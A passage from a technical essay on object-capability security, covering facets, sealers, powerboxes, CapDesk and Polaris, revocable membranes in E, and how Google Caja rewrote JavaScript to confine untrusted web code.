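This refutes the charge that capability systems are especially hard to audit, but the officer still has nothing as convenient as the list. Someone has to know which objects are wrappers, read the code of each one, and assume that any unread wrapper passes on everything it holds. Fred Spiessens, Yves Jaradin and Peter Van Roy built a tool, SCOLL, that calculates such bounds from descriptions of how objects behave. This reduces the work, but the descriptions still have to be accurate.

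### Facets of one object

A wrapper stands in front of a stronger object. Sometimes there is no need for a stronger object at all, because a programmer can divide the power when creating the objects. In this function, which varies an example of Miller's, two objects share one variable:

```
def makeCounterPair() {
    var count := 0
    def up   { to incr() { return count += 1 } }
    def down { to decr() { return count -= 1 } }
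    return [up, down]
}
```

In a parking garage, the program at the entrance could hold `up` and the program at the exit could hold `down`. After two cars enter and one leaves, the count is 1. If the entrance program sends `decr` to `up`, E reports an error because `up` has no such method. Miller calls `up` and `down` facets, objects that offer different operations on shared state. The caretaker and its gate are also facets, since they share the variable `on`.

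Facets avoid the weakness described above, in which the object behind a wrapper returns a reference to itself. No object in the garage has both powers, so a careless method cannot return one that does. A method could return the slot that holds the count, but a reader can see from the few lines of code that neither facet ever does.

The example leaves one channel open between the two programs, because both methods return the new count. The entrance program can work out how often the exit program has called `decr`, and the two could use the count to signal to each other. If Alice wants to prevent this, she should make both methods return nothing. She can then give whoever runs the display a third facet with only a `read` method.

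### Sealers and unsealers

The patterns so far start with a power and hand out part of it. A sealer and unsealer instead let two references together provide access that neither provides alone. James Morris, who showed that Gedanken had the properties of a capability system, described the idea in 1973.

The sealer takes any object and returns a closed box. The box is useless to anyone who does not have the matching unsealer, which takes a box and returns the contents. Despite the vocabulary, the mechanism needs no encryption. A shared variable is enough:

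```
def makeSealerPair() {
    var tray := null
    def sealer {
        to seal(contents) {
            def box { to open() { tray := contents } }
            return box
        }
    }
    def unsealer {
        to unseal(box) {
            tray := null
            box.open()
            def found := tray
            tray := null
            return found
        }
    }
    return [sealer, unsealer]
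}
```

Anyone who holds a box can call `open`, but this only places the contents in `tray`, a variable that the caller can't see. The unsealer empties the tray, calls `open` on the box, and then reads the tray. If the box came from a different sealer or is an imitation made by Bob, the tray is still empty and the unsealer returns null.

Suppose Alice seals the ledger file, then gives the box to Bob, a courier, and the unsealer to Dana. Neither Bob nor Dana can read the file until Bob delivers the box to Dana, who can then unseal it and get the file. Capability programmers call this rights amplification. It is consistent with the rule that only connectivity begets connectivity, because the box held a reference to the file from the start, and the box and the unsealer were already connected through the tray.

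E programmers have used sealing to build a simple form of money. Each purse has a private function that subtracts an amount from its balance, and it releases that function only in a sealed box. All purses of one currency share the unsealer. When Carol deposits ten dollars from a purse that Bob sent her, the following happens:

1. Carol calls `mine.deposit(10, payment)`.
2. Her purse requests the sealed subtraction function from Bob's purse.
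3. Her purse tries to open the box. If Bob's purse is counterfeit or belongs to another currency, this fails and the deposit stops.
4. Her purse calls the function, which raises an error if the payment purse holds less than ten dollars and otherwise subtracts ten.
5. Her purse adds ten to its own balance.

Bob can't raise his balance without lowering another, and Carol can't subtract from Bob's purse at will, because only the code inside her purse can use the unsealer. She has to trust the currency's creator, who can create new purses with any balance.

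### The powerbox

The file Bob needed was fixed in advance in the bookkeeping program, but the user of a word processor chooses a file later, in a dialog. A powerbox is a trusted component that turns a user's choice, such as picking a file, into a reference to that one thing. *The Powerbox* (NowhereMan, 2006) applies this idea to an operating system in which an application starts with little more than read-only access to its own files and libraries. There, the dialog for opening or saving a file also grants the application the capability to use that file.

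The sequence is short.

1. The application asks the powerbox to let the user choose a file.
2. The powerbox, which has access to all the user's files, displays the dialog. The application cannot see the list of files or click in the window.
3. The user picks a file or cancels.
4. If the user picked one, the powerbox returns a reference to it. Otherwise the application gets nothing.

A powerbox is also a form of attenuation, in which the user decides at each request how much access the application gets. It does not stop an application from requesting access too often or for a bad reason, and a user who picks the wrong file still gives the application access to that file.

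Some current desktops have a version of this. The community list *awesome ocap* describes the file chooser of XDG Desktop Portal, a service for sandboxed Linux applications, as similar to a powerbox. The application receives the file's address as text, which would normally be a step back, because such an address names a file without granting access to it. It works here because the sandbox hides the user's other files, so the application can't reach them by knowing or guessing their addresses.

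### CapDesk and Polaris

CapDesk was a proof-of-concept graphical desktop written in E, mainly by Marc Stiegler. Its applications, which Miller calls caplets, were also written in E. When a user double-clicked a file, dragged it onto a caplet or selected it in a dialog, CapDesk sent the caplet a reference to that file. Some caplets also needed standing access. An email program, for example, had to reach a mail server every day, so the user granted that connection once, during setup.

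A hostile program might imitate another program's window to trick the user into handing over a file. CapDesk therefore labels the windows of confined applications with petnames, which come from the user's own local list and which the applications cannot control. By Miller's count, CapDesk and the DarpaBrowser together implement eight of Ka-Ping Yee's ten published principles for secure user interfaces.

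CapDesk ran on a conventional operating system and held all of its user's rights, because it had to be able to grant access to any file the user might choose. A flaw in CapDesk would therefore expose everything the user had, and so would any program the user started outside it.

It also could not run Excel, which was not written in E. Polaris restricted such programs on Windows XP without changing them or Windows. The operating system would normally have used the same user account for everything, but Polaris ran each application in a separate account that started with very few rights. When the user opened a spreadsheet, Polaris gave that account access to the one file. As ERights' *What's New?* points out, this requires only that the operating system's access lists work. Polaris thus used access lists to build something close to a powerbox.

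According to Miller, Polaris users regularly ran spreadsheets with macros (small programs inside the document) switched on, because a malicious macro could no longer reach their other files. Such a macro could still ruin the spreadsheet it came in. Polaris could confine Excel as a whole but could not divide authority among its parts, so a faulty square-root function in Excel's math library could access everything Excel could. Miller describes CapDesk and Polaris working together on one user's desktop, but as of 2006 nobody had combined them.

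A caplet can go further than Excel, because its startup code can give each module only part of what the caplet received. Miller argues that limits at successive levels multiply. He pictures a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource it could damage. The height of a row is the chance that an attacker takes over that program, the width of a column is the harm from abusing that resource, and a cell is filled if the program has authority over the resource. The filled area measures the risk.

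Suppose a user runs ten programs, each with a 1% chance of being taken over, and has 100 files, each counting as one unit of harm if compromised.

| How the user's authority is divided | Calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Every program can reach every file | 10 × 0.01 × 100 | 10 |
| Each program can reach five files | 10 × 0.01 × 5 | 0.5 |
| Only one of five equally vulnerable modules in each program can reach those five files | 10 × 0.002 × 5 | 0.1 |

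Miller concedes that the knowledge needed to put real figures in such a table is mostly unavailable, so his argument is about structure and he offers no measurements. The table above also omits the platform. CapDesk and the operating system can reach all 100 files however finely the programs below them are divided, and they may account for most of the remaining risk once those programs are well confined.

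### The DarpaBrowser and its review

The hardest test of these patterns was the DarpaBrowser, a web browser that Combex, a company founded to commercialize E, built as a caplet. It could use a plug-in from an untrusted source as its renderer, the component that turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen. A renderer has to receive the page and draw in the window, so the browser could not isolate it completely. The aim was to let the renderer do its job without giving it access to the user's files or the rest of the browser's authority.

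The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for a security review by David Wagner and E. Dean Tribble in 2002. They examined E itself (release 0.8.12) as well as CapDesk and the browser.

Miller writes that they found many vulnerabilities. Mettler and colleagues cite the best-documented ones, which are bad entries in E's list of approved Java methods. These were errors in E's implementation, so removing a bad method from the list fixes the vulnerability without changing the rules for how references spread.

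However, E was designed to build on Java's libraries, which made errors of this kind likely. Java programs that draw windows usually relied on Swing, a large library written without capabilities in mind. E release 0.8.21 added support for SWT, an alternative that, according to ERights, is simple enough to tame, unlike Swing. If so, correcting the list one entry at a time did not fully fix the problem with Swing, and a capability-safe desktop also needed a smaller library.

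The reviewers judged the browser exercise favorably overall, calling it "at or beyond the state of the art in security". They thought E's architecture was a promising way to build boundaries between mutually untrusted components, but noted that many questions remained open. They did not conclude that the browser was safe to use, and four years later Miller still described it as a proof of concept.

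Neither reviewer was a complete outsider. The release under review included a component by Tribble that made E's interpreter faster, and Wagner later helped design Joe-E. Their familiarity with the subject probably helped them find flaws, but it is also a reason to trust their praise of the architecture less than the vulnerabilities they reported.

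## Membranes that wrap everything crossing a boundary

A caretaker forwards arguments and results unchanged, so direct references to Carol can leak through it. To prevent this, a membrane starts as a single wrapper around Carol and then wraps every reference that passes through it in either direction. One switch controls all the wrappers. According to Miller, a membrane separates Bob and Carol even if both try to stay connected.

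### The code for a membrane

Miller's version in E is a caretaker with one extra function, `wrap`. The code below changes a few names and the layout.

```
def makeMembrane(target) {
    var on := true
    def wrap(inner) {
        if (Ref.isData(inner)) { return inner }
        def wrapper {
            match [verb, args] {
                if (!on) { throw("disabled") }
                def wrappedArgs := map(wrap, args)
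                wrap(E.call(inner, verb, wrappedArgs))
            }
        }
        return wrapper
    }
    def gate {
        to disable() { on := false }
        to enable()  { on := true }
    }
    return [wrap(target), gate]
}
```

1. `var on := true` creates the switch. It sits outside `wrap`, so every wrapper in this membrane checks the same variable.
2. `def wrap(inner)` defines the function that the membrane applies to each value that crosses.
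3. `Ref.isData(inner)` tests for plain data, such as a number or a piece of text, which `wrap` returns unchanged.
4. The `match` clause, the `if (!on)` check and the gate work as they did for the caretaker.
5. `map(wrap, args)` applies `wrap` to each argument and collects the results in a new list.
6. `wrap(E.call(...))` sends the message on with the wrapped arguments, then wraps the answer. E returns the value of the last expression in the clause, so the caller gets the wrapped answer.
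7. The last line wraps the target, which creates the first wrapper, and returns it with the gate.

Alice never has to list the objects she wants to separate. The boundary grows as references cross it.

### One exchange from start to finish

Suppose Carol has a `watch` method that takes a listener, notifies it at once, and returns an object that can cancel the subscription. Alice calls `makeMembrane(carol)` and gives Bob the resulting wrapper, W1. Bob then calls `watch` on W1 with his own listener.

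1. W1 finds that the switch is on. The listener is not data, so W1 creates a wrapper for it, W2, and calls `carol.watch(W2)`.
2. Carol calls `W2.changed(carol)`, passing a direct reference to herself. This is the leak that defeated the caretaker.
3. W2 wraps the argument, creating W3, and calls `listener.changed(W3)`. The listener answers with the text "ok", which goes back to Carol unwrapped.
4. Carol creates the subscription and returns it. W1 wraps it in W4, and Bob receives W4.

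| Wrapper | Object behind it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | Carol | Bob |
| W2 | Bob's listener | Carol |
| W3 | Carol | Bob's listener |
| W4 | The subscription | Bob |

When Alice calls `gate.disable()`, all four wrappers stop working. Bob gets an error from W1 and W4, and his listener gets one from W3. Carol can no longer notify the listener through W2. Bob can still use his listener directly, Carol can still use the subscription, and Alice still has her original reference to Carol. With a caretaker, Bob would still have working references to Carol and the subscription, and Carol would still have one to the listener.

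A wrapper checks the switch only when a call begins. If the listener alerts Alice during step 3 and she disables the membrane, `watch` still runs to the end. Bob receives W4, which doesn't work, but if Carol had returned text, he would have received the text.

Running the parts on different machines creates a worse timing problem. Stefan and Mitchell, in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, examined a version in which the switch is a separate object. The wrapper messages the switch to check whether it is on and receives "yes". Alice then turns the switch off, but the wrapper still forwards Bob's message. They reproduced this with a caretaker spread over three E processes, and fixed it by putting the switch and the forwarding code in the same object. The code above avoids this problem when it runs within one vat, because Alice's code cannot run between the check and the call.

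### Data that nobody can take back

Miller explains in a comment on the `isData` line that data provides only knowledge, which is irrevocable. If the membrane wrapped a number but still let Bob use it, he could work out its value and write it down, and switching off the wrapper would not erase his copy.

A membrane therefore cannot protect a secret that has already crossed it. After revocation, Bob still has the text of every ledger he read and every password Carol told him. To protect a password, Alice has to stop it before it first crosses.

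Text that works as a reference is harder to handle because it gives access as well as knowledge. In *Conundrum*, a thread on the forum of the Spritely Institute, which develops capability-based networking software, one participant describes calling a web service through a revocable membrane. The service returns a token for later requests. The membrane treats the token as ordinary text and passes it unwrapped, so the client can keep using it after revocation.

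Stefan and Mitchell demonstrated a similar failure in Tahoe-LAFS, a file system whose capabilities are random strings. Its designers claimed that a user with read-only access to a directory could get only read-only access to anything inside it. In the attack, a user with write access to the directory saved its read-write string in a file there. A second user, with read-only access, read the file and could then write to the directory. The attack worked on Tahoe-LAFS's public test system. A membrane could not have prevented it, because Tahoe-LAFS cannot tell a capability from other text.

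An E reference written out as text would cross a membrane in the same way. To prevent this, Alice has to deny Carol the means of making such strings or deny Bob the means of using them. If she only denies Bob the means of using them, he can still pass the string to somebody else.

Another contributor to the *Conundrum* thread describes a design for HP Enterprise Services, which was to manage client companies' use of cloud services. Employees would receive their access tokens only in encrypted form. Each employee would have a proxy that could decrypt a token and make the request, so an employee could not bypass the proxy by copying the encrypted token. HP laid off the team before it could build the system, and the contributor assumes that the design has problems nobody has found.

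### Rules other than revocation

A programmer can replace the line `if (!on)` with any test of the message, and that test will then apply to every object that Bob reaches through Carol.

A read-only membrane, for example, automatically wraps every object that comes back and applies the same list of permitted messages to it. With the previous section's read-only directory, the programmer had to remember to wrap each returned file. The membrane's list still has to suit every kind of object on Carol's side. If one of them has a `get` method that removes an item from a queue, a membrane that permits `get` will let Bob remove items.

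The rule may also need to differ by direction. A list that permits only reading would block Carol's call to `changed` on Bob's listener. Sandstorm's (2015) membrane library for Cap'n Proto, a system for calling objects in other processes, has one policy function for calls going in and another for calls coming out. Each function can let a call proceed, redirect it to a different object, or make it fail. The function receives the unwrapped target so that it can build a replacement around that target. Sandstorm warns programmers not to return the target itself, because the call and any references it introduced would then bypass the membrane.

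To log calls, Alice can add a line that records each `verb` before the call. Storing the arguments as well is risky, because if Bob can read the log and it contains an unwrapped reference to one of Carol's objects, he can use that reference to bypass the membrane.

Alice can also put a membrane around a loader. The loader receives the code as data, and the membrane wraps the references Alice supplies and the new object the loader returns, so the loaded code never has an unwrapped reference to anything outside. When Alice has finished with a plug-in, she can switch off the membrane to cut every connection between the plug-in and her program, including any the plug-in made while running. This doesn't stop the plug-in from looping forever, since it shares her process. Miller's code also doesn't free the plug-in's memory, because each wrapper keeps a reference to its target in case Alice switches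 the membrane back on.

### What can get around a membrane

A membrane controls only the references that pass through it. If Dave has direct references to both Bob and Carol, he can introduce them, and their connection will survive revocation. But if the membrane is the only link between two groups of objects, no reference can travel from one group to the other without a wrapper, because only connectivity begets connectivity.

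A mutable object that both sides can use directly also lets references bypass the membrane, because Carol can store a reference in it and Bob can take it out. E has no mutable global variables, but if `isData` treated a mutable list as data, the list would cross unwrapped, and Bob and Carol could exchange references through it. The test must therefore accept only immutable values that contain no references. The code above does not wrap an error that Carol raises, so it relies on the language to keep references out of exceptions, as Joe-E does.

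Alice keeps a direct reference to Carol throughout. If she passes it to Bob by mistake, or stores it in an object that he can reach, the switch no longer controls his access.

### What membranes cost

Miller writes that the simplified code has the security properties he needs but "is not yet practically efficient". One reason, visible in the trace, is that `wrap` keeps no record of what it has already wrapped, so Bob's side ended up with two wrappers for Carol. The problem is worse for references that go back and forth. If Bob passes Carol an object and she returns it, he gets it back inside two new wrappers. After ten round trips, a message to that object goes through twenty wrappers, and each of them adds another layer to every reference in the message.

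Practical membranes avoid this by removing the wrapper when a reference returns to the side it came from. ezyang's *What is a membrane?* treats this unwrapping as part of the definition. Unwrapping also lets programs recognize their own objects, but it limits what revocation can undo. Suppose Bob has wrapped references to two of Carol's objects, a log and an alarm, and passes the alarm to the log. With unwrapping, the log gets a direct reference to the alarm and keeps it after Alice switches off the membrane, so she can't undo the connection Bob made. With Miller's code, the log would get a wrapped reference that stops working when she switches off the membrane. Sandstorm's library unwraps, and its documentation calls this the right behavior for most uses because many interfaces need to recognize an object they handed out earlier.

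Python's developers were considering the approach of Zope, a web framework that put a list of permitted names around each object. In a message to them, *new security doc using object-capabilities*, Hopwood (2006) observes that Zope had in effect built a membrane, and that wrapping every object this way adds a lot of overhead. In a pure capability system, programmers can give out separate objects with separate powers, such as the two facets of the parking-garage counter, and use membranes only where they need them.

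### Membranes inside membranes

Membranes from different authors can work together without planning. Miller returns to Cassie's low-level program, which may write integers to a variable but can never store a reference there. The program gives the write function to a component that might have bugs, but does so through a membrane so that it can later cut off the component's access. Each write still reaches Cassie's function, so her rule applies even if she doesn't know the membrane exists.

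How long a reference should last is less clear when several membranes are involved. Brinkmann (2007), in *Forward*, a mailing-list message about operating-system kernels, considers a program that fetches a reference through one membrane when another already limits it, so that both limit its lifetime. As programs repeat such operations, each reference can depend on many membranes and each membrane can govern many references, and the system has to store all these links. The case is simpler when one membrane lies entirely inside another, because the inner one ends whenever the outer one does and the system needs to record only the inner one.

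In *Re*, his reply the same day, Shapiro (2007) argued that the problem was worse. He held that the result of a call should end as soon as any reference used in the call ends, including the arguments, and that nobody can know in advance which will end first. Brinkmann doubted that the arguments should count. In a further message, Shapiro explained that capability researchers had been discussing a membrane with this rule, but conceded that they also used the word for the general mechanism. He proposed calling his version a "causal dependency membrane". He concluded that a kernel should not implement membranes, because doing so would impose one revocation policy on every application.

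Miller's code follows a simpler rule than Shapiro's. Suppose Bob reaches a printer through one membrane and a document through another, and the printer turns the document into a print job. Only the printer's membrane wraps the job. If the document's owner revokes access, the job can no longer read the document, but Bob can still send messages to the job. Under Shapiro's rule, he would lose access to the job as well.

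### Where the name comes from

ezyang traces membranes to the figure in Miller's 2006 dissertation that contains this code, but the name is older. Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy (2005), in *Capability confinement by membranes*, cite a message called "Revoking Capabilities" that Miller sent to the E mailing list in January 2003, and Sandstorm's library cites the same message. In March 2005, Jaradin and colleagues knew of no detailed design or implementation.

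They used "membrane" for a different feature, designed for the language Oz, that gives each piece of running code a set of values it may use. They took the term from the Kell calculus, a mathematical model of distributed programs. With this feature, a program can refer to a value without having the right to use it, and they admit that this brings back the confused deputy problem. They note that Miller's kind of membrane avoids the problem because a reference to a wrapper is different from a reference to the object behind it.

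In a comment on ezyang's post, Miller writes that he coined the term but did not invent the concept. He credits KeySAFE, a security design for KeyKOS that Susan Rajunas described in 1989. The dissertation also credits KeySAFE at the end of its chapter on confinement, but does not mention membranes there, so the connection between KeySAFE and membranes depends on his later comment. Another reader asked whether he had taken the word from someone called Salzer, who had supposedly used it forty years earlier, and Miller replied that he did not know of that use. He also partly withdrew his claim that he was the first to use the idea in a programming language. At about the same time, other researchers had developed closely related wrappers to check the arguments and results of functions that programs pass to one another.

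## How Caja rewrote JavaScript to confine untrusted web code

In 2008, a website could show a stranger's program in one of its pages by adding the program's script directly to the page. The script could then do anything the site's own scripts could do, such as delete the user's inbox on a webmail page. The site could instead put the program in an iframe, a separate web page displayed inside the first one. Browsers keep pages from different sites apart, so the script could not reach the mail, but it also could not share objects with the surrounding page. Miller, Samuel and colleagues observe in *Caja* (2008) that most sites used neither method and stripped the scripts out of other people's content.

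Caja (Spanish for "box", pronounced KA-hah) was a Google project to make the first method safe. It rewrote ordinary scripts so that they could use only the references the page gave them. According to co-author ihab in *Google Caja*, Miller had joined Google after creating E, and Mike Samuel already had a JavaScript parser and a prototype for adding extensions to Google Calendar.

### Iframes, ADsafe and FBJS

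A page could work with code in an iframe only by exchanging messages with it. In *DOM Sandboxing* (2011), OWASP's notes from a meeting on browser security, Caja developer Jasvir Nagra calls this "essentially programming with strings and callbacks". He also asks how a program could combine libraries from two strangers if each library needed its own iframe.

Iframes also left embedded code with some dangerous powers. Willison (2008), in *7 posts tagged "opensocial"*, points out that a gadget, a small program embedded in an iframe, could redirect the whole page to launch a phishing attack. Nagra adds that a script in an iframe could still learn which sites the user had visited and probe other machines on the user's network.

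Two rival systems also tried to make a stranger's script safe to put directly in a page. ADsafe, by Douglas Crockford of Yahoo, rejected any script that went outside a safe subset of JavaScript, much as Joe-E's verifier does for Java. Like Caja, FBJS rewrote scripts, and Facebook used it for applications on its own site. *Yahoo!/Google Caja Javascript Sandbox* (2009), a developer's comparison from Metablocks, rates Caja as more flexible than FBJS because Caja tried to support regular JavaScript, while FBJS offered a limited set of JavaScript-like functions.

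West, in *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja*, preferred ADsafe to Caja because it left the programmer's code alone and, if its rules were solid, would protect the page equally well. But few existing scripts follow such rules, and Desmet and Nikiforakis, in *Sandboxing Javascript*, list this incompatibility as the drawback of safe subsets. The drawback they list for systems that rewrite code on a server is that the script no longer goes straight from its author to the browser.

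### How JavaScript broke the rules

Caja's designers started from the third edition of the JavaScript standard, published in 1999. JavaScript avoids the problem that disqualifies C++, because its programs cannot forge references, but the third edition broke capability discipline in other ways.

- All scripts in a page share one global object. Through it they can reach `document`, which represents the whole page, and they can leave references there for one another.
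- Scripts also share built-in objects that they never have to name. Every array, for example, inherits its methods from `Array.prototype`, so a script that replaces a method there changes the behavior of everyone's arrays.
- An object's properties are public. Any code with a reference to the object can read, change or delete them. The only private state is in variables that a function captures from the scope around it, as in E.
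- The keyword `this` refers to different objects depending on how a program calls a function. If a script calls a function meant to be a method without naming an object, `this` becomes the global object.
- The `with` statement makes an object's properties look like variables. In `with (o) { var x = 3; }`, the assignment changes `o.x` if `o` already has a property called `x`, so a reader cannot tell from the code alone what a name refers to.
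- `eval` runs a piece of text as code, which a checker that examined the program beforehand has never seen.

The standard also allowed browser makers to add properties to the core objects. Some had put `eval` on `Object.prototype`, so every object inherited it. Scripts had no reliable way to detect such additions, so Caja had to block properties its developers did not know about.

### From a script to a confined module

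Miller and colleagues describe a process with four steps.

1. The site passes the stranger's script to a program called the cajoler.
2. A static verifier, which reads the script without running it, rejects forbidden constructs such as `with`.
3. The cajoler rewrites the rest of the script, replacing most operations on objects with calls to checking functions.
4. The host page loads a runtime library, `caja.js`, which contains those functions. It then loads the rewritten script, called a module, and gives it an object holding its initial references.

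Suppose a weather gadget contains these lines:

```
var city = place.name;
panel.title = city;
panel.refresh();
```

Under the rules in the specification, the cajoler turns them into roughly this:

```
___.loadModule(function (___, IMPORTS___) {
    var place = ___.readPub(IMPORTS___, "place");
    var panel = ___.readPub(IMPORTS___, "panel");
    var city = ___.readPub(place, "name");
    ___.setPub(panel, "title", city);
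    ___.callPub(panel, "refresh", []);
});
```

The name `___` refers to the runtime library. The gadget uses `place` and `panel` without declaring them, so they are free variables, which a browser would normally look up in the global object. The cajoler instead makes them properties of `IMPORTS___`, the object that the host page supplies. If the gadget mentions `document`, it gets whatever the host has put there under that name, or `undefined` if the host has put nothing.

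This is loader isolation, and the imports object corresponds to the table of references passed to E's loader. Each module gets its own global environment, so the weather gadget cannot communicate with a gadget that handles the user's bank account unless the host gives both a reference to the same mutable object.

Caja made two exceptions by letting every module read the clock through `Date` and get random numbers from `Math.random`. The designers admit that the clock is ambient authority and makes covert channels harder to block. A poor random number generator could also let a module infer how often other modules had used it.

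When the module calls `___.readPub(place, "name")`, the library goes through these checks:

1. If the property name ends in an underscore, it returns `undefined`.
2. If the library has already marked the property as readable, it returns the value.
3. If `place` is a plain record or array and the property is its own, not an inherited one, the library marks the property as readable and returns the value.
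4. In every other case it returns `undefined`.

The verifier could have approved `place.name` before the script ran, but a script can also write `place[key]`, where `key` is text computed while the program runs. The designers assumed that no practical analysis could safely predict such values, so they put the check in the running program.

Caja's designers wanted rewritten code either to behave like the original or to fail. JavaScript sometimes ignores a forbidden assignment and keeps running, which an attacker could use to leave a program in an inconsistent state. Caja raised an error instead where practical.

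### Underscores and frozen objects

Many of Caja's rules depended on how a name ended. The verifier rejected names ending in two underscores because Firefox used them for special properties. One of these, `__proto__`, led from an object to the object it inherited from, so a script given one object could have used it to create more like it. Caja reserved names ending in three underscores for its own records, so guest code could not access them.

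A property whose name ends in one underscore is "protected", meaning that code can use it only through `this`, from inside the object. The specification describes this rule as enforcing a convention, so that programmers could keep their usual style.

Caja also added a way to freeze objects. If a script tries to change, add or delete a property of a frozen object, it gets an error. Functions freeze automatically before their first real use, along with the prototypes from which other objects inherit. A programmer can freeze a record or array by calling `caja.freeze`.

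Freezing affects only the object itself. A frozen list may still contain objects that change, and two modules that share the list could communicate through them. Isolation requires freezing everything reachable from a shared object too. Caja's built-in objects met this condition, except for the clock and the random numbers.

### Stealing `this`

The underscore rule has a hole, which the specification illustrates with an example much like this one:

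```
function Vault(label) {
    this.code_ = "4711";
    this.label = label;
}
var vault = new Vault(function () { return this.code_; });
vault.label();
```

The programmer who wrote `Vault` expects `label` to be text. A hostile client passes a function instead, and `Vault` stores it as a property. When the client calls `vault.label()`, JavaScript sets `this` to the vault, and the function reads `this.code_` and returns the secret code. The underscore rule alone would allow that read because it goes through `this`.

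Caja prevents this by dividing functions into three kinds.

| Kind | How the cajoler recognizes it | How a script may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple function | It does not mention `this` | Without further restriction |
| Constructor | It has a name and mentions `this` | With `new`, or to set up an object of a derived type |
| Method | It has no name and mentions `this` | As a method of the object it belongs to |

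The client's function is a method by this test. A method may appear among the method definitions of a type but not as an argument to `Vault`, so the verifier rejects the program.

A script might still try to take a legitimate method from one object and use it on another. When the script reads the method as a value, Caja returns a wrapper tied to the original object, which raises an error if the script uses it on a different one. These wrappers are one of the few reasons correct code can behave differently after rewriting. If two point objects `a` and `b` share a `getX` method, ordinary JavaScript treats `a.getX` and `b.getX` as the same function, but under Caja they are different wrappers.

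### Cajita, the smaller language

Most of these complications come from `this`. The designers therefore defined Cajita ("little box"), a subset of Caja without `this`, prototypes or underscore-protected names. It was inspired by ADsafe, and they recommended it for new code. A counter in Cajita looks much like one in E:

```
function makeCounter() {
    var count = 0;
    return caja.freeze({
        incr: function () { return count += 1; },
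        read: function () { return count; }
    });
}
```

Alice can hand out `incr` or `read` on its own, as a facet.

Miller and colleagues describe Cajita as small enough for people to understand its security properties. Researchers later proved isolation for a closely related subset of JavaScript. Caja was designed to accept as much existing JavaScript as possible without losing those security properties.

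Cajita was also small enough to make sending its rewriter to the browser practical. A page could then run new code through `caja.cajitaEval`, a safe replacement for `eval` that takes the code and an imports object.

However, Cajita objects used more memory than ordinary JavaScript objects. A thousand counters in ordinary JavaScript can share one `incr` function, but this design creates a new function for each counter. Awad's *Cajita optimization strategy proposal* (2008) identifies these extra objects as Cajita's main performance problem.

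### Giving the guest part of the page

To display anything on a web page, a script needs the document tree, the objects that represent the page's headings, images and other elements. But West points out that a script can follow references from any element to its parent and eventually to `document`. Event objects, which browsers pass to scripts when a user clicks or types, contain similar references. The host therefore cannot safely give an untrusted script even one real element.

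Caja wrapped the elements and the events. A much simplified wrapper shows the idea:

```
function wrapElement(element, root) {
    return caja.freeze({
        getParent: function () {
            if (element === root) { return null; }
            return wrapElement(element.parentNode, root);
        },
        setText: function (text) { element.textContent = text; }
    });
}
```

The host chooses a rectangular area of the page, called a div, as the guest's root. The guest can move up the tree only as far as this div, and it receives another wrapper at each step. This combines taming with the idea behind a membrane. The guest also receives an object called `window`, which Nagra notes it may treat as the real one. The host's policy consists of the div and the functions the host gives the guest.

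HTML needed similar treatment, because markup can contain scripts. In West's example, the cajoler converts a search form into JavaScript calls that build the form piece by piece, so that Caja controls everything that reaches the page. He objects that visitors without JavaScript then don't see the form. Caja kept elements that were not on its approved list but gave them harmless names, so `<title>` became `<caja-v-title>`.

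Style rules and web addresses also give scripts power, and *On the (Same) Origin of Scripties* (Nagra and Samuel, 2010) lists ways any script can abuse it. A script could learn whether the user had visited a link by checking how the browser displayed it. It could also find out which machines were on the local network by requesting an image from an address there and watching for an error. Caja therefore checked CSS, the language for styling pages, against a list of permitted properties, and the host supplied a function that decided which addresses a guest could load.

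Nagra and Samuel argue that a social network cannot predict every threat and will lose developers if it gives them too little access. If the network controls a layer of wrappers, it can grant access generously and later restrict a dangerous function without waiting for browser makers or breaking the applications that use it. However, whoever maintains the wrappers must keep up with every browser.

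### From MySpace to Google Apps Script

When MySpace opened its developer platform in February 2008, eWEEK reported that Caja would make the platform's applications safe. The announcement came before ordinary users could run any of them.

Yahoo's use of Caja is better documented. In December 2008, Yahoo launched an application platform for My Yahoo and Yahoo Mail that relied on Caja. Willison (2008), in *Posts tagged caja*, quotes co-author Ben Laurie, who said the launch had given Caja 275 million users and guessed that it was now the most widely used capability language ever.

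By October 2009, Caja also protected gadgets on Yahoo's home page. In a message reproduced in Rees (2009), *Caja gadgets on Yahoo! home page!!*, Miller counted this page among the three most visited on the web, along with Facebook, which used FBJS. He concluded that rewriting had overtaken iframes as the main way to isolate code within pages served at huge scale. Yahoo still kept iframes in case Caja failed.

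Orkut, a Google social network, made Caja optional for its applications in March 2010 and promised to rank those that used it higher in its directory. Caja also protected users from honest programmers' mistakes. orkut (2010) gave the example of a gadget that displays in bold whatever the user types. If the programmer forgets to remove scripts from the text, an attacker can take over the gadget by tricking the user into pasting one. Under Caja, the pasted script does not run.

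Google Apps Script, which lets people add their own functions and windows to Google Docs and other Google products, used Caja to confine the code for those windows. Caja got no further than a demonstration in Google Wave, a collaboration tool. According to ihab, the demonstration showed active programs running inside shared documents, and Google canceled Wave two days later.

### What confinement cost

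Popular JavaScript libraries often failed to pass the cajoler. Ficarra's *Google Caja* proposes a student project to find out why MooTools, jQuery and Prototype failed. O'Reilly's *Use Precajoled JavaScript Libraries* describes how teams at Yahoo adapted version 2.8 of Yahoo's YUI library, and how other developers got parts of jQuery and Prototype to work. Caja's promise to accept familiar code therefore held only partly for programs that depended on such libraries.

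Rewritten scripts were also larger and slower. Nagra and Samuel attribute the overhead to the added code, the checks during execution and the wrappers around the browser's functions. Researchers building a rival system inside Internet Explorer 8 reported that rewriting increased the data transferred by 50% to 450% and slowed scripts by 30% to 70%. Those ranges cover several systems, including Caja and FBJS.

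The fifth edition of the language standard removed much of the need for rewriting. It added a strict mode with more predictable scoping and a built-in way to freeze objects, which ihab credits to Miller's work with the standards committee. In browsers that supported it, Caja could use SES (Secure ECMAScript), a component that locked down the language's built-in objects and ran guest code without rewriting every operation. Older browsers still needed the rewriter.

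In January 2020, developers still disagreed about how much Caja slowed pages. When a user asked about putting about 20 third-party components on one page, Kevin Reid, who maintained Caja, replied that SES significantly slowed JavaScript and that the HTML and CSS sandbox added more work. In the same thread, *Caja performance recommendations* (Power, 2020), Miller called the overhead of both the old and new versions of SES negligible. Neither gave measurements. Miller was writing only about SES, so the HTML and CSS sandbox may explain part of the disagreement, but the two also disagreed about SES itself.

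### How guests escaped

In most of the documented escapes, Caja and the browser interpreted the same text differently, and the guest code obtained a reference that Caja was designed to withhold. The escapes did not disprove the rule that a program can use only the references it holds.

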